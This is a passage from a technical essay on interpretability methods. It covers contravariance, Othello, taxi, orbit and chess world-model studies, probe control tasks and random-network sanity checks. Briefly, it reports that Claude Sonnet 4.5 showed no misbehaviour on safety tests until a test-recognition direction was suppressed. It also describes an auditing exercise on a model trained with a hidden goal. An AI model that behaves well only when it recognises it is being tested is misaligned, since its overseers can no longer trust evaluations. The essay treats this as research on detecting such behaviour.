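Defenders of convergence can also argue from task difficulty. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, and the more alike any two of those networks are likely to be. For example, there are many ways to tell black squares from white ones, but perhaps very few ways to recognize thousands of kinds of objects in any light and from any angle.

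*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the idea into theorems. One concerns networks of ReLU units, whose output is zero for inputs below zero and then rises in a straight line, so its graph has a kink. Suppose a linear rule converts network A's activations into network B's at one layer, and another does so at the next. Linear rules can stretch and mix activations, but they can't remove a kink. Every kink that matters to A's next layer must therefore have a counterpart in B, which means that B has a matching unit.

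It follows that the share of A's units with an exact match in B is at least

m / d,

where d is the number of units in A's layer and m is the smallest number that any network of this design must use there to do the task. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80% match. If the task needs only 5, the theorem guarantees only 5%. Other theorems in the paper show that, for networks with little to spare, a linear match at the last layer spreads back to earlier ones.

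The theorems need strong conditions. Exact linear matches almost never occur in practice, although Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions. A large language model may also have far more units than a given task requires. Comparisons with brains provide some indirect support. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if brains share the common representation, whatever makes models more similar to one another should also make them more similar to brains. Yamins and Nayebi describe such a pattern in vision, hearing and language, where networks that perform better also tend to predict neural recordings better. They add that it is not obvious how much these correlations reveal about convergence.

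Contravariance helps the defense of toy tasks by suggesting that networks will resemble each other on hard tasks, but it also implies that easy tasks leave the most room for different solutions. If so, a tidy encoding in a network that balances brackets may be one of many that would have worked, and the toy task is the worst place to learn what training forces on a network. A defender could answer that a task with a short rule can still be demanding if the network has to get every unseen case right. That seems fair for the 113-hour clock, though a defender would have to argue it separately for each task. Even if a hard task has only one solution, that solution might take a very long time to describe.

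### Knowledge without a code for it

People who give the first reply often hold a specific view of what networks converge on, called the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the claim that every direction stands for something a person can name. If this is true, a large enough catalog of directions would completely describe the network.

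Critics within interpretability have argued that networks probably don't store all their knowledge as directions. Many successes in finding directions can't show that they do, especially when the methods were designed to find them. Some directions may also have no meaning outside the computation, like a counter in a computer program that tracks how often a step has run. Nobody could work out what such a counter is for from the program's inputs and outputs alone.

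The deeper objection is that a system can know something without explicitly representing it. A chess program might prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the first move led to better positions on average. The program stores its choice but may not store the reason, which lies in the search as a whole. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as if it were trying to reproduce, though it contains no statement of that goal.

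In the chess example, the method can be described briefly, but no variable in the program matches the reason for the move. So a network could fit the general argument by generalizing through a compact procedure, yet still lack the named variables that researchers usually count as a tidy finding. The example shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens. A language model may well not perform anything like a literal search in a single pass through its layers.

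### Known tasks as a check on the tools

The second reply avoids these difficulties, because a test case doesn't have to be typical. In a 2017 study, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, the MOS 6502, while it ran old video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found that disabling some of them stopped one game but not the others. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might conclude that the disabled part was specific to one behavior. But engineers designed the 6502, and they know that none of its transistors is specific to a single game such as Donkey Kong.

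The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied is about as orderly as a system can be, yet the methods they applied to it failed to show how it works. The methods also produced a neat but false account in which individual parts each served a single game. Jonas and Kording could tell because they already knew how the chip worked, and they recommended testing methods on artificial systems like it before trusting them on brains.

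Interpretability researchers have built similar test cases. Tracr, a tool that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, but compiled weights look little like trained ones. For InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test networks, researchers used ordinary training but also forced the networks' internal steps to follow a chosen program. It is hard to get both a realistic network and a known algorithm, because researchers can't be sure which algorithm a realistically trained network has learned, and imposing one may make the network unlike natural ones.

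Even so, if a method can't find a mechanism that its testers built into a small network containing nothing else, it deserves little trust on a large one. Success is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how the method would do on other kinds of structure.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal and decided to measure progress on proxy tasks. These tasks have checkable results and stand in for things the team cares about but can't yet test directly. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and concluded that it had learned little about what they were good for from its usual scores for reconstruction and sparsity.

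One of the team's examples came from Anthropic. Safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a misbehavior rate of 0%, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The value of this result depends on whether the change exposed behavior that the ordinary tests had missed, not on whether the model represents "this is a test" tidily.

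The proxy-task view supports only half of the second reply. The DeepMind team agrees that methods need objective tests, but it left toy models and very small language models off its list of generally useful settings because their quirks may not carry over to advanced systems. It wants stronger justification for projects that use these models. It also warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could pass a badly designed test but miss real deception.

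### How test cases can select the tools

If researchers pick their methods by how well they work on tidy cases, the bias can return through the methods, even if nobody ever cites a toy network as evidence about networks in general. Suppose two tools have the following success rates, and researchers then use them in a domain where 20% of the cases are tidy:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy cases explained | 95% | 80% |
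| Messy cases explained | 20% | 70% |
| All cases explained in the new domain | 35% | 72% |
| Tidy share of those explanations | 54% | 22% |

On a benchmark made up entirely of tidy cases, tool A scores 95 and tool B scores 80, so the researchers who chose tool A did nothing wrong by the benchmark's standards. In the new domain, tool A explains fewer than half as many cases as tool B, and more than half of its explanations describe tidy structure. Tool B would have given a nearly accurate picture of the domain. With everything else equal, the ratio s₁/s₀ in the selection formula is 4.75 for tool A and about 1.1 for tool B.

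These numbers are invented, and how far this has happened in practice is unclear. But some popular tools have tidiness built in. Sparse autoencoders treat activations as sums of a few directions, and some are also built on the assumption that a feature is rarely both faint and important. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, researchers make such assumptions either because they expect them to be true of the data or because the results will be easier to understand. In the second case, they are choosing the tool because its output is tidy.

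Using realistic models doesn't automatically solve the problem, as Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025. Researchers often create test cases by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a small, specialized set of texts, to give it a false belief or a secret word. Minder and colleagues ran random, unrelated text through models before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations on the first few tokens. The average difference was enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data. When they added this difference to the model's activations, the model produced text resembling that data.

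A method that recovers a planted belief from such a model may therefore be detecting an unusually strong signal, and could fail on a belief the model acquired in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues suspected that the models had overfitted to a narrow set of texts. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces, which suggests that researchers can make their test cases more realistic if they check for them.

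Blind tests reduce the bias further. One group plants some structure in a network, and a second group looks for it without knowing what it is. The second group therefore can't use the answer to choose a variable, or keep adjusting the analysis until the expected picture appears. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three found the goal, partly by searching the training data, so the exercise didn't only test methods that look inside the network. Casper's two puzzles were also blind tests.

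Keeping the answer secret isn't enough if every planted answer is tidy. Planted answers can also be messy, because a researcher can specify 200 overlapping rules with exceptions, or a random table, as precisely as a formula. A good set of test networks would include some of these and some networks with nothing planted. Testers could then record how often a method misses messy structure and how often it falsely indicates a neat mechanism. But somebody still has to write the planted structure down, which nobody can do for a messy domain.

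## What second looks at board games, maps and orbits found

Besides testing methods on networks with planted structure, researchers have run harder tests on well-known networks, most often the Othello network from 2022. The representation of the board that its creators found inside it has held up well. How the network uses that representation is messier, and so is the behavior of similar networks on unfamiliar sequences.

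### The board inside the Othello network

Li and colleagues trained their network to predict the next move from lists of squares such as E3. Neither the board nor the rules appeared in the data. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 expert games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the copy trained on random games, 5.17% for the copy trained on expert games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. When the random training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was still 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain the low error rate.

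Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Linear probes' error rates never fell below 20%, and the researchers concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly.

To test whether the network uses this information, they picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different disc there, and let the computation continue. They had to repeat the change at each later layer because the network otherwise partly restored the original disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked on positions that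 can't arise in a legal game, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that had learned only which moves tend to follow others would probably not respond this way.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's representation of the board was linear after all. Linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy when squares were labeled "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% when they were labeled "black", "white" and "empty".

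With the old labels, a linear probe had to compute an exclusive-or, because a disc's color depends on both whose disc it is and which player is about to move. Color itself is of little use to the network, because it predicts moves for both players with the same weights and a move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that attend only to every other move, as one would expect if it tracks discs as the current player's or the opponent's.

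The new labels made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding a fixed vector to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with no intervention. They could also erase a disc by adding the vector for "empty", and they found further directions for the discs flipped on the latest move.

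Here, the first analysis made the network look less tidy than it was, the opposite of what critics of known-structure tasks worry about. But researchers could find the better labels because they knew Othello. In a messy domain, someone whose linear probes were wrong a quarter of the time would have no obvious way to tell whether the labels were wrong or the network had no simple code. Trying one set of labels after another until a probe works is also a form of the analysis filter, but the interventions make it hard to dismiss the "mine" and "yours" labels as a lucky choice.

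An untrained network is also a fairly easy baseline to beat. A probe could do well using only a record of who played where, because many discs keep their color for several moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with predictions from summaries of the game that leave out which discs flip. The fullest summary gives the move number, the square's position, whether anyone has played there, which player did and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed color, so only accuracy above that level is evidence that the network has tracked the flips. The evidence that the network represents the board is strongest when the probes use the labels "mine" and "yours".

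The encoding may be even neater than the 2023 work suggested. Ordinary linear probes learn a separate direction for each of 192 combinations of square and label. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colors as distinct concepts and looks for structure shared by those directions.

However, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) finds that the network represents squares that matter for the next move better than those that don't. Training directly rewards information that helps with the next prediction. The other squares can still be recovered with better-than-chance accuracy, partly because they may matter later in the game and partly because the network uses the same weights in positions where those squares do matter. This suggests that the neat, complete board is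 partly a by-product of learning to predict moves.

### Many local rules

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network works out the board before it finds the legal moves. They compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network had the right set of legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves often came first, and more often as the game went on. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Changing the encoded board still changed the predictions in those late positions, which suggests that the network uses several methods at once.

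In 2024 another group looked for the algorithm behind both steps and found many local rules. One neuron, for example, responded when a player had just moved to A4 and there were already discs on B4 and C4. It pushed the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". That change was often right, and later layers usually corrected it when it was wrong. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which is useful because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early on.

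To study how the model gets from the board to legal moves, the group looked for neurons that detect particular patterns of discs. A move in Othello is legal if, in at least one direction from the empty square, an unbroken run of the opponent's discs ends at one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns. The group found 610 neurons that each matched, with an F1 score above 0.99, a set of patterns that all make the same move legal.

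F1 combines two ways of being right. Precision (P) is the share of a neuron's activations that occur when one of its patterns is present, and recall (R) is the share of boards with one of the patterns on which the neuron is active. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a pattern is present on 1,000 of 60,000 boards. A neuron that is active on 1,000 boards, 990 of which have the pattern, has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.99. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because a neuron that is never active would be correct on 98% of the boards even though its recall and F1 would be zero.

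Neurons in three of the eight layers covered 75.2% of the patterns at an F1 above 0.99, and 90.6% when the threshold was lowered to 0.9. The group couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside these rules, but it found none. Its best guess was that the network had learned a bag of heuristics. Others have reported something similar for arithmetic in language models.

Several people replied that an algorithm running on parallel hardware may always look like this. A program for finding legal moves would loop over the squares and directions, checking them one at a time. A network has to run these checks in parallel, so it needs separate parts for them, and nothing in the result looks like a loop. Someone without the source code would see the same algorithm as hundreds of unrelated checks.

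The number of patterns supports this reply. If there are d squares between an empty square and the edge of the board in some direction, counting the edge square, the run of opposing discs can have any length from 1 to d − 1. Adding these up over every square and direction gives 672 patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, or 1,036 in total. One short rule, applied to each square, direction and length, therefore generates the whole list.

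The reply works less well for the step from moves to board. The A4 rule sometimes gives the wrong answer, so it isn't one piece of an exact procedure. A defender can still say that the network's design leaves few alternatives. Working out the flips one move at a time would take up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, and it can't pass a finished board from one move back to the early layers at the next. Making rough guesses and correcting them may be close to the best it can do. That would explain why the computation is untidy, but no one has found a short description of it.

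Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how many neurons follow short rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from facts about the board, such as whether D1 is "theirs". Each tree could check at most four facts before making a prediction. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the trees predicted more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7). When they replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, but removing the neurons made its predictions much worse.

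Singh and colleagues also switched off only the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one particular pattern. Outside the center of the board, this cut the probability of the matching move to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, it did so in only 0.76% of cases. The neurons therefore roughly follow their rules, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability, and Singh and colleagues concluded that they were missing other mechanisms. More than half the neurons in the layer had no good short tree, though some might follow longer rules. The 913 short rules also add up to a long description of the network.

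### Playing more than one move

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on all the random games, every model made an illegal top prediction less than 0.1% of the time. A linear map could also align one model's activations with another's, with up to 99% accuracy even without examples of which activations should match, so the models had arranged what they learned in similar ways. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide. It shows that the result doesn't depend on one architecture, but models trained on the same games could also share the same shortcuts.

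When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If they had made errors on each move at the one-move rate, the total would have been less than 0.2%. On championship games, the two-move error rates were between 21.9% and 37.2% with the full training set.

The original measure of legality is also incomplete because it covers only the network's top prediction. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that an Othello network gives to all illegal moves. The total was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes on the same network could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move landed on an occupied square, captured nothing or was the other player's move.

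### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It can't make an illegal move until a column is full, which may be hundreds of moves away.

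They proposed two tests that check continuations further ahead. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes that reach the same street corner on the way to the same destination. A network that tracks the state should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network recognizes the continuations that are possible from one but not the other. A network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

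Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence began with an origin and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" and "east". One training set contained shortest routes, another shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third random walks. They also applied their tests to the two original Othello networks. The table combines their results with Li and colleagues' figures for the Othello networks' legal moves and decoded boards.

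| Training data | Top prediction legal | State decoded by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Taxi, random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 95% | 91% | 0% | 27% |
| Othello, random games | more than 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

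The taxi probes were linear and identified the current intersection, while the Othello probes were nonlinear and identified the contents of each square. In both tasks, probes recovered the state with more than 90% accuracy from networks that failed the other tests almost completely.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, using an algorithm that kept to real streets and added a new one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. They also made a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's error rate, and it looked much more like Manhattan. A sound internal map with occasional slips therefore doesn't explain the distorted map.

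The failures mattered when a route had to change. The network trained on shortest routes normally produced a valid route 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, as if a road were closed, only 69% of its routes were valid. When they replaced 10%, only 8% were valid. The random-walk network did much better, still finding a valid route 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns and 74% of the time when they replaced three-quarters.

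The same thing happened in Othello. After random changes to 10% of its moves, the network trained on championship games completed only 5% of its games legally, while the network trained on random games completed 97%. The best-known tidy result in the field comes from a network trained on random games, which people don't normally play. A researcher who had studied only the championship network could have decoded the board, though less accurately, from a network that usually failed to finish a game legally after a few unusual moves.

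The random training set was also more than 100 times as large, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random versus human play. The compression test is also strict, since one disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. A network trained on expert games may give a legal but terrible move a probability just above the 1% threshold after one opening and just below it after another. But the detour results, which don't depend on that threshold, support the same conclusion.

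### Planets and the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues' later work tests what a network can do with its knowledge on a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their method an inductive bias probe. Despite the name, it doesn't read activations. It uses the way a network generalizes from a few examples to infer what it has already learned. For Othello, the test has four steps:

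1. Label every possible board 0 or 1 at random, so that the label depends only on the board.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small number of games with these labels.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other games.
4. Repeat with many new labelings, and check whether games that lead to the same board get the same label and games that lead to different boards get different ones.

A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer not trained on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello therefore did not make the transformer more likely to generalize according to the board. In four other architectures, training on the game raised the score for identical boards and lowered the score for different ones.

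The networks tended to lump together boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one of them to write out the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This fits the finding that Othello networks most accurately encode the squares they need for the next move. It is also consistent with the accuracy of linear probes, because a network can represent the whole board while fine-tuning relies on features that are easier to reuse.

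Their main example was planetary motion. They simulated planets orbiting suns, turned the positions into sequences, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million of them. It predicted the planets' future positions with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's theory explains these orbits by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. If the transformer had learned something like this, a few examples should be enough to teach it to report the force.

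After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network still predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not include distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

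The network needn't contain any of the laws these formulas express. A formula search always returns something, so it may produce a different odd formula for each sample just because the predictions are poor. The task was also harder than it sounds, because a planet's own mass affects the force but barely changes its path around a much heavier sun, so its positions give little information about that mass. Vafa and colleagues did show that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without being able to apply Newton's law to a closely related task.

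### When a network did learn the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem in the same orbit network. The training procedure had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers. Neighboring bins therefore started out unrelated, and training made them only partly similar. The best linear readout of position had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clusters. A network that can't represent distances accurately is unlikely to represent a force that depends on distance.

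Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the networks received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and about 0.999 for the force. They call the networks given 100 positions Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and those given two Newtonian.

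The result for two positions follows naturally from the physics. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²,

where r is position and a is acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network can get the first two terms by simple addition and subtraction. To predict the planet's path accurately, it mainly needs to work out the acceleration, so it isn't surprising that a linear probe finds the force inside.

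Physical structure can therefore emerge in a fairly ordinary transformer, and the negative result from 2025 depended partly on how the researchers had encoded the data. The network that saw 100 positions could also be mistaken for a failure. It had a tidy encoding of the orbit and made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian network, but a researcher who looked only for forces would have thought it had learned the physics imperfectly.

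Still, Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian network by limiting it to two positions, and they chose that limit because they knew the form of Newton's law. Nobody could choose a limit that way for an undiscovered law. The team's simulations were also simpler because gravitational strength was the same in every solar system, so the force on a planet depended only on its position. Their evidence for the force comes from linear probes, so it doesn't show that the network would apply the law to a new task, which the 2025 study tested.

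### Chess games that force a mistake

The tests on taxi routes and Othello used random samples, which may miss a network's worst errors. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for errors directly, using chess. They trained 24 networks on six collections of random, human or computer-generated games, with four training methods. Between 94.65% and 99.98% of each network's predicted moves were legal.

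They then had each network play Black against an opponent designed to make it break the rules. On each turn, the opponent chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Each network played 1,000 of these games, starting from positions ten moves into games from its own training data.

All 24 networks made some illegal moves, and for most of them at least one strategy forced an illegal move in nearly every game. A network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, compared with 17% when White followed the network's own preferred legal moves. Small error rates do add up over a long game, and even a network that plays legally on 99.75% of moves will make an illegal one within 70 moves about 16% of the time. Some failures came only after the game had passed 150 moves, the length of the longest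 training games, when many networks suddenly became unreliable.

The networks trained on 16 million human games seemed much sounder at first. With ordinary next-move training, the strongest opponent succeeded in only about 39% of games. But this rose to 67% when games began with 20 random legal moves, and to 86% with 60. The networks' apparent grasp of the rules depended partly on where the games started, much as the taxi networks did well only when there were no detours. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that a network trained this way mostly stays within the kinds of positions good players reach, where it has few chances to go wrong.

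Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the chess position from each network's last layer. Training the network and the probe together, which pushed the network to encode the board, barely changed how often it predicted illegal moves. The changes to the activations that would most improve the probe's answer were also nearly at right angles to those that would most improve the predicted move. These results are weaker evidence than the Othello interventions, because a network may use the board in its middle layers but no longer use it in the last one.

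The most telling result comes from a test in which the opponent chose moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. Even then, 86% of the illegal moves made by the network trained on 10 million random games were also illegal on the decoded board. The network predicted these moves even though a simple probe could recover a position in which they were illegal. A network can therefore encode the state tidily while its computation is untidy and its behavior is incoherent.

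## Whether the tools return the structure the researcher expects

As the chess networks showed, decoding a variable is weak evidence about how a network behaves. It can also be weak evidence about the activations, because some of a probe's accuracy may come from the probe itself or from information already in the input. Other tools have similar problems. If a method tends to return simple structure whatever the network contains, using it on messier tasks won't correct the bias.

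### Probes that learn the task themselves

Suppose a probe uses a language model's activations to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and gets 97% of them right. The model may have computed each word's part of speech, or the probe may have memorized which label goes with which word, since the activations also identify the word and most words have one usual part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing them word by word. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is its selectivity. These are their results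 for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes scored equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units scored almost as well on a control task with meaningless labels. For the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe did slightly better on the control version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular way of limiting probes at the time, did not reliably help.

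The control can also change conclusions about where a network represents something. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

Later work criticized the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that random labels don't resemble language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although another test had pointed the opposite way. Using the control task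 this way assumes that success on random labels comes only from the probe, but activations that identify each word clearly also make those labels easier to learn.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how many bits it takes to specify the labels given the activations. Memorizing a label for every word takes many more bits than a simple rule does.

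Researchers now also design controls to test for specific shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patches from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying the step. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other. Comparing Othello probes with a record of who played where also tests for a suspected shortcut, and both controls required the researchers to think of the shortcut first.

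### Random networks that look interpretable

Another check is to run the whole analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed a dead salmon in a brain scanner photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested a great many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so by chance some seemed to respond.

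Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a deeper version of this problem, because many incompatible explanations can fit the same activations. As a minimum safeguard, they propose comparing each result with the same analysis on copies of the network that have random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

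They tried this on three probing tasks. In the first, probes on the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive. These probes beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies of BERT at any layer. A random network presumably preserves enough information about the words for a probe to detect "terrible". In the second task, labeling parts of speech, the test distinguished the two only at the middle layers.

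The third was a known-structure task, predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer. Probes could recover some geography from the embeddings alone, but they did better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so the trained layers added to what was already in the embeddings.

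The test is also easy to fail with only 20 random copies, because a single copy that ties with the trained network raises p to 2/21, or about 0.095. The result for film reviews therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in later layers.

Sparse autoencoders can produce convincing results from random networks too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model described what activated each dictionary entry, then used the description to judge whether marked words in new examples activated that entry. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well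 for random networks as for trained ones. When the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word's embedding, the descriptions performed near chance.

This suggests that much of the score came from the text. Most words are rare, and a random network still gives each word its own pattern, so an autoencoder can learn an entry that responds to a single word and is very easy to describe. Entries from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those from random networks mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The usual score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the score and don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

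They also cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that rare items in text, such as unusual words, tend to correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare. If so, tidy findings from board games are less likely than findings from text to be artifacts of the input, which is a reason to test tools on board games.

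In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. All four types reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones.

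Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which they kept some parts at or near random values:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from dictionary entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

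The last measure is an intervention. For example, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French.

These comparisons are less damning than they look, because the most successful baseline was only partly random. Training could change each entry as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. An entry equal to 0.8r + 0.6f meets that condition, where r is the starting direction and f is a learned direction at right angles to it. Its similarity with f is 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline's entries could therefore have learned a good deal.

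When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variance reproduced fell to 0.58 and the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6. But the best single entry still predicted concepts as well as the best entry in a fully trained autoencoder, at 0.70 in one comparison. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, as in the salmon study.

### A feature the network uses but barely shows

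Random baselines help researchers catch structure that training didn't create, but researchers can also make the opposite error and miss something the network did learn. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show how easily that can happen. They trained a small network to give two answers about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy answer was a copy of one input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The network learned to give both perfectly on new lists.

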